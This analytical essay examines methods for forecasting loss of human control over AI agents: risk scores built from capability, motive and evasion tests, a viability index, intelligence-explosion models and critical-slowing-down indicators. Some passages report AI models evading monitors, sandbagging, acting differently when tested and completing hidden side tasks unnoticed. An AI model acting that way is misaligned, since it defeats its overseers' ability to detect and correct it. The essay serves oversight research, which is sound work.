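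These experiments are better evidence of cause than the correlations, but they don't test the formula. If the failure rate is proportional to the risk score, and capability and evasion stayed the same, a fall in the failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25 should accompany a 22% fall in the motive score. Huang and colleagues report the new failure rates but not the new motive scores.

### Testing the claim of prediction

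Huang and colleagues say that their score has "prospective predictive validity", meaning that it predicts failures before they occur. But the predictors and the outcomes both come from contained tests, some of which measure much the same thing. Three of the 11 evasion tasks measure whether a model can get a risky action past a monitor, which is also required for a failure in the scenarios. These three tasks make up about 27% of the evasion factor, and all of the evasion term in the four scenarios built around sabotage. Some correlation would therefore appear even if the score did not predict any other kind of failure.

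In other places, the same label covers different behaviour. The sandbagging tasks measure whether a model hides its ability in a test, but in the scenarios "sandbagging" can mean leaving a forbidden act out of a report, so nobody would expect the task results to predict the scenario results precisely.

At least one scenario tests obedience more than motive. The agent is instructed to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program that it is supposed to destroy. Complying is dangerous, but an agent that complies is following instructions rather than pursuing an aim of its own. Models also differ in how readily they follow a prompt's suggestions. A compliant model could score high on the motive questions and fail more of the scenarios for that reason alone, which would produce a correlation without any misaligned motive.

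Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort the results without weakening the correlation. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would have both a low score and a low failure rate, so the prediction would seem correct. Like the win rates in the oversight games, the score also does not account for time, because the monitor in the evasion tasks reads the record of a run only after the run has finished.

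Huang and colleagues' results don't show that multiplying the three factors is better than averaging them. The researchers don't report how well an average, or the evasion score alone, would have predicted the same failures. When no factor is close to zero, a product and an average will rank most models in a similar order, so if one correlates highly with failures, the other may too. Models with two high factors and one near zero would be the most informative, because the average predicts a fair number of failures for them and the product predicts almost none.

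Huang and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so any validation has to use simulations. They describe the scenarios as independent of the component tests. This claim has some merit, because most of the component tests isolate a single behaviour, while the scenarios require an agent to combine several over a long task. The researchers based the scenarios on behaviour documented in earlier studies, and they call the exercise a proof of concept. They also accept that the simulations need to be more realistic, that the product leaves out finer interactions between the factors, and that the tasks will need updating as agents gain new tools and work together more.

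Anthropic's reasoning about monitoring involves one such interaction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to complete a hidden side task without being noticed, it succeeded 18% of the time while a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic relies on limits of this kind when it argues that fairly modest monitoring is enough. If capability and evasion rise together, an operator can't change one in the formula while holding the other fixed.

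The main limitation for early warning is that Huang and colleagues compare different models at a single point in time. Gemini 3 Pro has more failures than GPT-5.2, but that doesn't show that a rise in either model's score would come before a rise in its failures. Testing this would require fixing the tasks and the formula in advance, scoring successive versions of one model, and recording when failures began to increase in work unlike the test tasks. If the score rose first, the interval between the two increases would be the score's lead time.

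## Estimating the time left before the boundary

If a margin of 0.40 shrinks by a steady 0.02 a week, it reaches zero in 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 weeks. If the operator's response takes 12 weeks, it has to begin within the next eight.

Real readings are noisy. Suppose each weekly reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the operator fits a straight line to ten of them. The slope then has a standard error of about 0.0033, so a fitted decline of 0.02 a week has a 95% interval of about 0.0135 to 0.0265. If the current margin is treated as exact, the time left is between 15 and 30 weeks. The range extends further above the central estimate than below it because the time left is the margin divided by the slope. If the interval for the slope included zero, the range would have no upper limit. A 20-week record narrows the range to between 18 and 23 weeks, provided the margin shrank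 at a steady rate throughout.

If the decline is speeding up, fitting a straight line to a longer record makes the estimate worse. Suppose the margin is 0.40 and shrinking by 0.02 a week, and that rate rises by 0.001 every week. After t weeks the margin is 0.40 − 0.02t − 0.0005t², which reaches zero in 14.6 weeks. A line through the last ten weekly readings falls by 0.0155 a week, the average rate for that period, and gives an estimate of 26 weeks. A line through the last 20 readings gives 38 weeks.

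### The Viability Index

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) builds this kind of estimate into RiskGate, a program that allows or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. Its boundary consists of three limits. The safety limit caps drift, which is how far the agent's recent outcomes and tool calls have moved from a reference pattern. The fairness limit caps the largest gap between the rate at which RiskGate blocks one group of customers and the rate for everyone else. The stability limit caps how erratically RiskGate's own threshold-setting algorithm behaves. An agent can breach any of these limits while people still control it, but the same calculation would work for a margin that measured control.

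For each limit, the distance to a breach is

d = (limit − reading) / limit

This is 1 when the reading is zero, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. The Viability Index (VI) is a weighted average of the three distances, after cutting each off at −1 and +1:

VI = 0.5 × d(safety) + 0.3 × d(fairness) + 0.2 × d(stability)

RiskGate fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the slope b is negative, the predicted time until the index reaches zero is t* = −VI / b.

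Marín and Chaudhary relate t* to Aubin's exit function, which gives the time at which a system starting from a given state first breaks one of its limits. Inside the viability kernel, some course of action makes that time infinite. They show that t* approximates the time at which the average index reaches zero, as long as the index's path is nearly straight. However, an exit time is the time until the breach, not until the point of no return, so an operator has to subtract the response time even from a perfect estimate.

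To check for curvature, RiskGate also fits a quadratic curve to the 50 values and divides its root-mean-square error by that of the straight line. If the ratio, ρ, is below 0.85, the program warns that t* is unreliable. This threshold misses a good deal of curvature, since with 50 independent readings a bend is statistically significant at the 5% level when ρ is about 0.96. The warning doesn't correct t*, and RiskGate runs the check only on request.

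The same on-request mode gives a range for t*. It resamples the errors around the line in blocks, refits the line 1,000 times and discards every refit in which the index isn't falling. The index never reaches zero in those refits, so discarding them makes the range look more definite than the data justify.

### Is t* conservative?

Marín and Chaudhary call t* a conservative estimate, but their own example shows it erring on the dangerous side. A hypothetical agent screens 500 loan applications, and the gap between the block rates for a minority group and for other applicants widens steadily from zero to 0.26. The limit is 0.25. At application 300 the gap is 0.156, so the fairness distance is 0.376, and it falls by 0.00208 with each application. The safety and stability distances hold steady at 0.960 and 0.833. The index is therefore

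0.5 × 0.960 + 0.3 × 0.376 + 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.76

and it falls by 0.3 × 0.00208 = 0.000624 per application. Dividing one by the other gives a t* of about 1,219 applications. But the fairness distance enters its warning band, which starts at 0.05, after about 157 applications and reaches zero after about 181. The estimate is nearly seven times too long.

The disagreement is partly about the word "conservative". The index cannot reach zero unless the agent has breached at least one limit, but the agent can breach a limit while the index is well above zero. If the straight-line approximation holds, t* is therefore an upper bound on the time left before the first breach. Marín and Chaudhary use "conservative" in this sense, but for an early warning, a conservative estimate would be a lower bound. They defend the design by saying that the index is meant to predict failure of the whole system, while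 separate checks on each limit catch single failures.

In this example the index would never reach zero. Because of the cut-off at −1, a fairness gap of any size can subtract at most 0.3, while the other two limits contribute 0.65. The index would settle at about 0.35, above the 0.3 threshold at which it triggers an intervention. RiskGate does intervene at application 300, but only because the gap has passed a separate target. An ordinary significance test on the gap, which Marín and Chaudhary present as the slower, reactive alternative, would have raised an alarm at about application 408, still 73 applications before the breach.

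They suggest calculating a separate t* for each limit. For fairness this gives 0.376 / 0.00208 = 181, which is correct. An operator would then act on the shortest of the three estimates. This removes the error from averaging, but with noisy data the shortest estimate will tend to be too short, which would cause more false alarms.

Separate estimates would not help with dangers that build up without changing any of the three readings. In another of the paper's examples, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below a $5,000 approval threshold. The index stays near 0.91 throughout, and a separate rule that examines the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer.

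Both examples are calculations from assumed values. Marín and Chaudhary did not test the framework quantitatively, so there are no measured detection rates, false-alarm rates or errors in t* for a real agent. The 50-value window may also be too long. They cite simulations in which agents began to drift after a median of 73 interactions. If each interaction yields one value of the index, filling the window takes more than two-thirds of that time.

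### Runaway AI research

A straight line is most misleading when a process speeds itself up, as AI research might if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this feedback could compress years of progress into months or less, and that people could lose control of superhuman systems as a result. In their model, software quality A grows according to

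dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε)

The exponent ε measures how strongly progress feeds back into itself. It equals the returns to research effort (1.40 in the central estimate) minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find (1.01), or 0.39. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If it is positive, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Chan, Winter and colleagues treat that date as the point where the model breaks down. Their caution has a good precedent. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s.

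Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add randomness to the model to find out how uncertain the date is and how early an observer could detect the acceleration. Improvements arrive at random, and each one multiplies A by the same factor, which raises the rate at which later ones arrive. If each improvement adds 10% to A, it multiplies the rate by 1.1^0.39, an increase of 3.8%. Li and colleagues set the initial pace at one doubling of A every 4.5 months, so the first improvement takes 0.62 months on average. Each later wait is on average 3.6% shorter than the one before, and the average waits form a geometric series that adds up to 17.0 months. These results describe a model, and Li and colleagues state that they are not forecasts of AI development.

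The infinity also depends on improvements taking effect immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time to go round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. However, with a three-month delay, the logarithm of A still doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Capability would still cross a boundary at any finite level, but the 17-month figure would no longer apply.

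### Why the forecast does not sharpen

In this model, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time is the same near the end as at the start. After any number of improvements, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole with every wait shortened by the same factor. The expected time left and its standard deviation both shrink by that factor, so their ratio stays the same.

When each improvement raises A by 10%, the standard deviation is always 13.6% of the expected time left. At the start, the mean is 17.0 months and the 5–95% range is 13.4 to 21.0. When the mean has fallen to 5.56 months, the range is 4.40 to 6.88. The range is narrower in months but not as a proportion of the time left, so a plan that needs a fixed proportion of that time is no safer. Fewer, larger improvements make the date less predictable. The standard deviation is 4.4% of the mean for 1% improvements and 37%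 for improvements that double A.

The timing of a response should therefore depend on the current pace of progress rather than the calendar. If each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes 12 months to prepare has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The model starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day has only an 86% chance of being ready in time.

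All this assumes that the observer knows ε, which nobody does. One estimate of the ratio between the returns to research and the difficulty of finding ideas has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and a ratio below 1 means no explosion. Li and colleagues fit a distribution to that interval for illustration, which gives a 74% chance of an explosion. If an explosion occurs, the median wait in the version without random arrivals is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. The mean wait is infinite because values of ε just above zero produce extremely long waits, so an operator would need to plan with percentiles instead.

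The estimate also depends on the choice of model. The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from the wider economy. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

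An observer also uses some of the remaining time to establish that progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues consider an observer who records the waits between improvements and decides once, after n waits, whether the rate is constant or has been rising from the start. The observer knows the initial rate and how much each improvement would raise it.

Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the rate with each improvement. For 10% improvements, ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.1) = 0.0372. If progress is accelerating, the rate after k improvements is higher by a proportion of roughly kℓ. A single wait is weak evidence of this acceleration, because the standard deviation of these waits equals their mean, so a proportional shift of kℓ in the mean is only kℓ standard deviations.

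To combine independent waits, the observer adds the squares of their shifts. After n waits, the squared separation between constant and accelerating progress is

ℓ² × (0² + 1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²) ≈ ℓ²n³ / 3

The best cut-off lies halfway between the two, so a wrong decision requires chance to move the evidence by half the separation. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than z = 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. Keeping both kinds of error at 5% therefore requires a separation of 2z:

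ℓ²n³ / 3 = 4z²

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

For 10% improvements, this gives 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, or 29 improvements. They arrive after an average of about 11.2 of the expected 17 months. The formula is exact only in the limit of very small improvements, and Li and colleagues also calculate the exact minimum. With 29 waits the error is still 5.4%, so the observer needs 30, which takes 11.4 months. Their results for four sizes of improvement, with times in months, are:

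| Effect of each improvement on A | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Average time left | 5–95% range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.07 | 9.36–10.82 |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.56 | 4.40–6.88 |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 | 1.67 | 0.85–2.80 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.64 |

The formula gives 130, 29, 8 and 4 when rounded up, so it is never too low by more than one. A larger improvement is more informative, but it takes so long to arrive that the observer finds out later. With 10% improvements, a five-month response would often come too late even if it began on the day of the decision.

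Li and colleagues chose conditions that favour the observer. Their calculations suggest, but do not prove, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the 10% case, that would be about 46 improvements, which would take nearly 14 months and leave about three months. If the size of ℓ is also unknown, no fixed number of waits is enough, because a sufficiently slow acceleration looks the same as constant progress. The 5% error rate applies only to a single decision. An observer who repeated the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms and need a different rule to control them.

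Nobody observes these improvements directly either. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure for August 2026, 3.1 agent-workdays of running time per human workday, which measures activity rather than progress and doesn't reveal ε. Developers each publish different statistics on how much AI speeds up their research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether these are the most important ones for forecasting. Anyone monitoring this in practice would first have to decide what counts as one improvement, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

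### The race between oversight and capability

Faster AI research could also speed up research on oversight. Li and colleagues model this as a race in which a fixed share of the automated workforce works on oversight and the rest on capability. Oversight capability, S, has its own returns to research effort and its own rate at which ideas get harder to find. Subtracting that rate from the returns gives an exponent for oversight, ε_S, which can be compared with ε, the exponent for capability.

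As capability approaches infinity, the ratio S/A falls to zero if ε_S is smaller than ε and grows without limit if ε_S is larger. The share of the workforce assigned to oversight doesn't affect which of these happens. If the exponents are equal, the ratio settles at a level that depends on the share. For example, if returns to oversight research were 1.20 instead of 1.40 and ideas got harder to find at the same rate, ε_S would be 0.19. In the late stages, every tenfold increase in capability would then reduce the ratio by about 37%, whatever the share.

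The share of the workforce assigned to oversight still affects how much time is left. In the version without random arrivals, moving half the workforce from capability to oversight multiplies the time to the explosion by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, from 16.65 months to 44. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a fixed budget for safety research is useless.

Preventing the explosion doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. With the central estimates, capability growth slows to an exponential rate if the share diverted from capability research rises to 47% when A is ten times its present level and to 85% when A is a thousand times that level. But Li and colleagues construct a case in which capability grows only exponentially and nearly the whole workforce ends up working on oversight, yet S/A falls to zero because oversight research has much weaker returns.

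They also warn that using S/A to judge whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption. The mathematics does not show that people lose control at a particular ratio, or that control is safe while the ratio is constant. In the oversight games, success rates for the same gap in general capability varied widely by task. An operator would need to establish how S/A relates to actual oversight success before using it as a margin.

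Li and colleagues recommend measuring the returns to oversight research and how quickly its problems get harder, as well as its budget. The data for this are poor. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) find in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Without that comparison, we can't tell which exponent is larger.

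## Computing critical slowing down from monitoring data

The forecasts in the previous section all require a measured margin or a model of growth. An operator with neither can look for critical slowing down by using ordinary monitoring data to estimate how fast the system recovers from small disturbances. The estimate depends on several choices, and a poor choice can hide an approaching boundary.

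### Recovery rate, autocorrelation and variance

Suppose a company tracks how many of an AI agent's actions are waiting for human review, and let x be the excess over the usual number. If reviewers work faster when the queue is longer, the excess might shrink at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = −λx, which gives x(t) = x(0) × e^(−λt)

With a recovery rate λ of 0.5 per hour, a burst of 100 extra actions shrinks to 61 after one hour and 37 after two. If λ falls to zero, the excess stops shrinking.

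In practice, new disturbances keep arriving. Let σ be their strength and Δt the time between readings. Each reading is then a fixed share of the previous one plus fresh noise:

x(next) = a × x(now) + noise, where a = e^(−λΔt)

*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) from this equation in two steps. Multiply both sides by x(now) and take the average, which removes the noise term because fresh noise is unrelated to the current reading. Then divide by the variance of x:

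AC1 = a = e^(−λΔt)

AC1 is therefore the share of a disturbance that remains at the next reading. The variance follows from the same equation. The noise that enters between two readings has a variance of (1 − a²) × σ²/(2λ). Once the system has settled, its total variance V is the same at every reading, so V = a²V + (1 − a²) × σ²/(2λ), and therefore

V = σ²/(2λ)

With Δt and σ both set to 1, the two measures change as follows:

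| Recovery rate λ | Time to halve a disturbance | AC1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 0.95 | 10 |

An AC1 of 0.90 means little without the interval between readings. It indicates slow recovery if readings are an hour apart, but a queue with a healthy λ of 1 per hour also has an AC1 of 0.90 if the company measures the queue every six minutes.

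Variance depends on the disturbances as well as the recovery rate. If the agent's work becomes burstier and σ² doubles, the variance doubles too, but AC1 stays the same. AC1 can also rise without any slowing if the disturbances start to arrive in clusters. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026), a critical review of these methods in climate science, warns that noise of this kind can cause both false alarms and missed ones. A rise in both measures is better evidence of slowing than a rise in one.

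### Systems with several variables

Most systems have more than one variable. Near its resting state, such a system responds to a small disturbance with a mixture of patterns, each of which decays at its own rate. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number whose real part is negative if the pattern decays. The dominant eigenvalue belongs to the pattern that decays most slowly, and λ is the distance of its real part below zero. When λ reaches zero, that pattern stops decaying and the resting state is no longer stable.

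AC1 approaches 1 only if the slowest pattern returns to equilibrium without oscillating. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) shows that for an oscillating pattern AC1 is r × cos ω, where r is the fraction of the oscillation's size left at the next reading and ω is the angle it moves through between readings. If one oscillation takes eight readings, ω is 45 degrees and AC1 never exceeds 0.71, even as r approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. Taking readings ten times as often raises that maximum to 0.997.

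Whether AC1 gives a warning also depends on which variable is measured. In a system with inertia and friction, the AC1 of the position approaches 1 near the boundary, but the AC1 of the velocity settles at a value set by the friction and gives no warning, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). If friction is strong, the position's AC1 is already so close to 1 that a further rise is hard to see. Similarly, *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) finds that for two interacting species, the AC1 of either one alone is generally a poor indicator, although each species' variance still grows.

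### From raw readings to an indicator

In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology develop rules for choosing the settings when monitoring machines such as robots and drones. For the signal, they recommend the controller's output, or the response of the motor that carries out its commands, because instability is likely to appear there.

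The next step is to remove slow trends, which raise AC1 without any change in stability. Van Beers and colleagues subtract from each reading the average of the latest D readings. If D is too large, the slow movements stay in. Let Fs be the number of readings per second and Fm the lowest frequency the operator wants to keep. Their rule is

D ≤ Fs / (4Fm)

which makes D at most a quarter of one cycle at that frequency. The operator then computes AC1 over a window of W readings, moves the window forward by one reading and repeats. Their rule for the window is

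W ≥ 8D

With the largest permitted D, the window covers two full cycles at Fm. At 100 readings per second and an Fm of 6.25 hertz, D is 100 / (4 × 6.25) = 4 readings and W is 32 readings, or about a third of a second. A longer window is better for detecting lasting changes, and a shorter one for brief episodes.

The right Fm isn't always obvious. In the 100-hertz example, the motor responds poorly above about 5 hertz, so the researchers set the cut-off slightly above that. When no such limit is known, they suggest choosing D so that the detrended signal fits the simple equation above, in which each reading is a fraction of the previous one plus noise.

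Detrending also changes AC1. If λ has fallen to zero, a system of the simple kind in the table should have an AC1 of 1, but subtracting the average of the latest four readings lowers it to 8/14, or 0.57. Smoothed or oscillating signals can have a higher detrended AC1. An operator therefore can't recover λ by putting a detrended AC1 into the exponential formula, and has to compare it with a baseline processed in the same way.

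*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build the baseline. The researchers collect AC1 values from normal flights and check whether the latest values resemble those or a second set representing failure. If they have no crash data, they assume that AC1 near failure lies between 0.9 and 1. This is partly why they prefer AC1 to variance, which has no upper limit, so they could not guess its value at failure. In preliminary tests, treating the AC1 value itself as the probability of failure caused too many false alarms, so they added the comparison with normal flights.

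### The simulated pendulum

Van Beers, Kim and colleagues tested the four-reading average and 32-reading window on a simulated pendulum balanced upright on a cart. A controller moves the cart to keep the pendulum from falling, while measurement noise and motor lag make balancing harder. They multiplied the force that topples the pendulum by a factor d, where 1 is normal, and ran 100 simulations at each setting. A run failed if the pendulum hit the ground.

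| Destabilising factor d | Runs that failed | Average angle error | Median AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.17° | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.14° | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.16° | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.59° | 0.83 |
| 3 | 98% | 31° | Not reported |

Between d = 1 and d = 2, AC1 rose from 0.74 to 0.79 while the angle error hardly changed. The error at d = 2 was slightly smaller than at d = 0.5, when the pendulum was easiest to balance, so anyone watching only the error would have seen nothing unusual. At d = 2.5, AC1 reached 0.83 and the error more than tripled, so either measure would have given a warning by then. At d = 3, the failed runs lasted 4.4 seconds on average.

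AC1 therefore responded to a smaller change than the error did. The experiment doesn't show how much lead time this would give, because d stayed constant within each run. Measuring lead time would require raising d gradually during a run and recording when AC1 crossed an alarm level and when the pendulum fell.

A second experiment used a lighter cart, which makes the pendulum move too fast for the controller to regulate. With a cart of 0.2 kg instead of 2 kg, the median AC1 was 0.79 and one run in 100 failed. At 0.1 kg, every run failed. In the first experiment, an AC1 of 0.79 corresponded to d = 2, and no run failed at that setting or the next. The same AC1 can therefore occur at different distances from failure, depending on what is weakening the system.

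The cart's starting position also affected AC1. Both experiments included a 2 kg cart with normal gravity, but the median AC1 was 0.74 when the cart started 10 cm off centre and 0.71 when it started in the centre. That difference is more than half the rise between d = 1 and d = 2. An operator who collected the baseline and later readings under different conditions could mistake such a difference for a change in stability.

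All these results concern a machine with a known resting state and a controller that acts 50 times a second. An AI agent whose tasks keep changing may have no comparable state to return to, so researchers testing language models have to establish one first.

### How much data AC1 needs

The medians in the pendulum table each pool 100 runs, but an operator usually has one system to watch. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of ocean currents, give the sampling variance of AC1 as about (1 − AC1²)/n for n readings. With an AC1 of 0.74 and a window of 32, the standard error is

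√((1 − 0.74²) / 32) = 0.12

This is more than twice the rise from 0.74 to 0.79, so no single window could reveal it. An operator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would need about 33 separate windows, or nearly 11 seconds of data. That figure is rough because the formula assumes the simple system in the first table and treats the baseline as exactly known. Short windows also tend to give readings that are too low, so the baseline windows must be the same length as the later ones.

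Consecutive windows share 31 of their 32 readings, so each new window adds very little information. A smooth rise in an indicator over a dozen windows can come from a single unusual stretch of noise. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) shows how rapidly AC1 fluctuates within one simulated run, even when the system is approaching a boundary.

Slow systems take much longer to monitor. For frequent readings, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also derive the window needed to tell a new recovery rate, λ₁, from a baseline rate, λ₀, using AC1:

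T > 2q² / (e^(−2λ₀Δt) × (√λ₀ − √λ₁)²)

Here q is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If λ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per hour and the company reads its review queue every hour, it needs about 770 readings, or 32 days of data, to detect the rise in AC1. The formula for variance gives about 790. In the ocean example, which has monthly readings and a faster recovery rate, a 50-year window was enough to detect the rise in variance at a point where AC1 needed about 75 years. This advantage depends on the assumption that the disturbances do not grow.

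A long window creates a different problem, because the calculation assumes that the recovery rate is roughly constant within it. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* points out that this assumption is harder to satisfy near the boundary, where each recovery takes longer and so requires an even longer window. If the company's queue deteriorated within two weeks, a 32-day window would mix healthy readings with unhealthy ones and understate the change.

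### Direction without distance

Even an exact recovery rate doesn't give the distance to the boundary. Consider a system that follows

dx/dt = μ − x²

where μ stands for outside conditions that are gradually getting worse. It has a stable resting state at x = √μ and an unstable one at x = −√μ. As μ falls to zero, the two meet and disappear, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation. To find the recovery rate, let y be a small displacement from the stable state, so that x = √μ + y:

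dy/dt = μ − (√μ + y)² = −2√μ × y − y²

For small y, the last term is negligible, so λ = 2√μ. At μ = 1, λ is 2, and at μ = 0.25, it is 1. A straight line through these points reaches zero at μ = −0.5, which is 0.75 away from the current value of 0.25. The real boundary is at μ = 0, which is 0.25 away. If μ falls by 0.25 a month, an operator relying on the straight line expects to have three months left but has one.

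Squaring λ solves the problem in this case, because λ² = 4μ is a straight line that reaches zero in the right place. But other instabilities follow other rules. Before a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillation, Lohmann notes that λ falls in a straight line. Squaring it then makes the boundary seem much too close. With readings at the same two values of μ and a true distance of 0.25, the estimates are:

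| Type of boundary | Estimate from λ | Estimate from λ² |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Hopf | 0.25 | 0.05 |

An operator who doesn't know which type of boundary lies ahead can be wrong by a factor of three in one direction or five in the other.

Knowing the type isn't enough either, because the rule λ² = 4μ describes a fold accurately only when the system is close to it. In a standard model with two stable states, dx/dt = x − x³ + μ, the lower state loses stability as μ rises to 0.385. Readings at μ = −0.231 and μ = 0 give recovery rates of 2.63 and 2. Extrapolating a line through their squares to zero puts the boundary at 0.32, which is too early. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) also reports forecasts that are too early for this model, but reports that forecasts for a simple sea ice model are always too late.

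That paper lists three conditions for a sound forecast. The observer must be able to estimate λ from the data, the measured variable must reflect the pattern that is slowing down, and the observer must know how λ changes with outside conditions. In its model of Atlantic currents, one obvious variable, the overall strength of the circulation, gave only a weak signal before a partial collapse. Before a later collapse, some variables fluctuated less and less all the way to the boundary. A system with a boundary on each side can also recover faster for a while as it moves away from one, then more slowly as it approaches the other.

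If conditions change quickly, even the direction may become clear too late. Lohmann simulated a system in which conditions moved steadily past a fold. AC1 approached 1 and the variance rose sharply only long after the fold, when the system had not yet collapsed but had no stable state left to return to. Those values were averages over 10,000 simulated runs. Estimates from single runs with a sliding window showed a much smaller rise, and removing the trend within each window reduced it further.

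The size of any change that follows critical slowing down is also uncertain. Lohmann points out that it can precede a minor rearrangement as well as a collapse. Telling the two apart requires a detailed model of the system, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Disturbing the system on purpose

An operator who only watches has to wait for disturbances and usually doesn't know how large they were. The alternative is to disturb the system deliberately and time its return. If x starts at x(0) and has fallen to x(t) after time t, the recovery rate is

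λ = ln(x(0) / x(t)) / t

For example, the company could add 100 harmless test actions to its review queue. If 37 of the extra actions remain after two hours, λ is ln(100/37) / 2, or about 0.50 per hour.

A deliberate push can greatly shorten the time needed to estimate λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and σ is 1, so x normally varies with a standard deviation of 2.2. One push ten times that size, with a single reading ten time units later, gives an estimate of λ with a standard error of about 0.025. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, passive monitoring would take about 300 time units to reach the same precision. The operator can also distinguish slower recovery from larger disturbances, because the size of the push is known.

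Larger pushes give more precise estimates of λ, but λ only describes recovery from small disturbances, and a large push could tip a system that is already close to its threshold. Repeating small pushes and averaging the results is safer. If each push is half the size, the operator needs about four times as many for the same precision.

The operator can make the task harder instead of pushing the system. In van Beers and colleagues' flight tests, mild propeller damage left a drone's AC1 unchanged in a hover but raised it on a figure-of-eight course.

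A deliberate disturbance tests only the part of the system it reaches. Adding items to the review queue tests whether reviewers can catch up after a busy period, but testing whether the agent still obeys an order to stop requires stop drills.

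## How reliable slowing-down signals have been in other systems

Researchers have tested critical slowing down as a warning of loss of control most directly on small drones. Ecologists and climate scientists have used it for longer and on many more systems, and their results show more clearly how it fails.

### Drones with damaged propellers

*Early warning signals for loss of control* (preprint December 2025, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) describes experiments in which Jasper van Beers, Marten Scheffer and colleagues damaged the propellers of a four-rotor drone, one at a time. The drone hovered, circled and flew between the corners of a box for about a minute per flight, sometimes in wind from a large fan. At 30% damage, it consistently shot upwards out of control, known as a flyaway. At 15%, flyaways happened occasionally on demanding flights,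 and at 10% the drone still appeared to fly normally.

The researchers computed AC1 for each rotor's speed in windows of 300 readings (0.6 seconds) and took the median for each rotor in each flight. They then calculated the probability that a median from a damaged drone is higher than one from an undamaged drone. If damage had no effect, this probability would be 0.5.

| Damage | Flights | Probability of a higher AC1 than without damage | 95% interval | Typical rise in AC1 |
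|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – | – | – |
| 10% | 105 | 0.59 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.006 |
| 15% | 92 | 0.76 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.027 |

These figures include the three rotors with intact propellers, because an operator would not usually know which rotor was damaged. Most of the rise came from the damaged rotor, so the signal would be stronger for someone who knew which one to watch. The intervals treat the four rotors as independent, but the rotors share a controller and fly through the same wind, so the intervals should probably be wider.

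None of the 247 flights ended in a crash. The researchers collected fewer successful flights where flyaways were frequent. The experiment therefore shows that AC1 rises as the drone becomes less stable, but it doesn't measure how long before a loss of control AC1 would rise.

A probability of 0.76 is also weak evidence for a single alarm. If healthy and damaged readings follow bell curves of the same width, it means that the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart. An alarm set at a level that 5% of healthy readings exceed would catch about 26% of readings at 15% damage, and only 9% at 10% damage. (The damaged readings actually varied more than the healthy ones, so the real rates would be somewhat different.)

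Suppose one reading in 100 comes from a drone with 15% damage. In 10,000 readings, the alarm would sound about 26 times for damaged drones and 495 times for healthy ones, so only 5% of alarms would be correct. Averaging ten independent readings from the same drone would raise the detection rate above 90% without causing more false alarms. Ten readings from one flight wouldn't achieve this, because the same gust of wind could affect them all.

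How much damage a drone tolerates also depends on its controller. A lighter drone with different flight software could still hover at 55% damage, partly because its software relies less on the accelerometers, which a damaged propeller disturbs. Its AC1 also rose with damage, but only at higher damage levels. AC1 therefore tracks the stability of the drone and its controller together, so the same damage can produce different readings on different drones.

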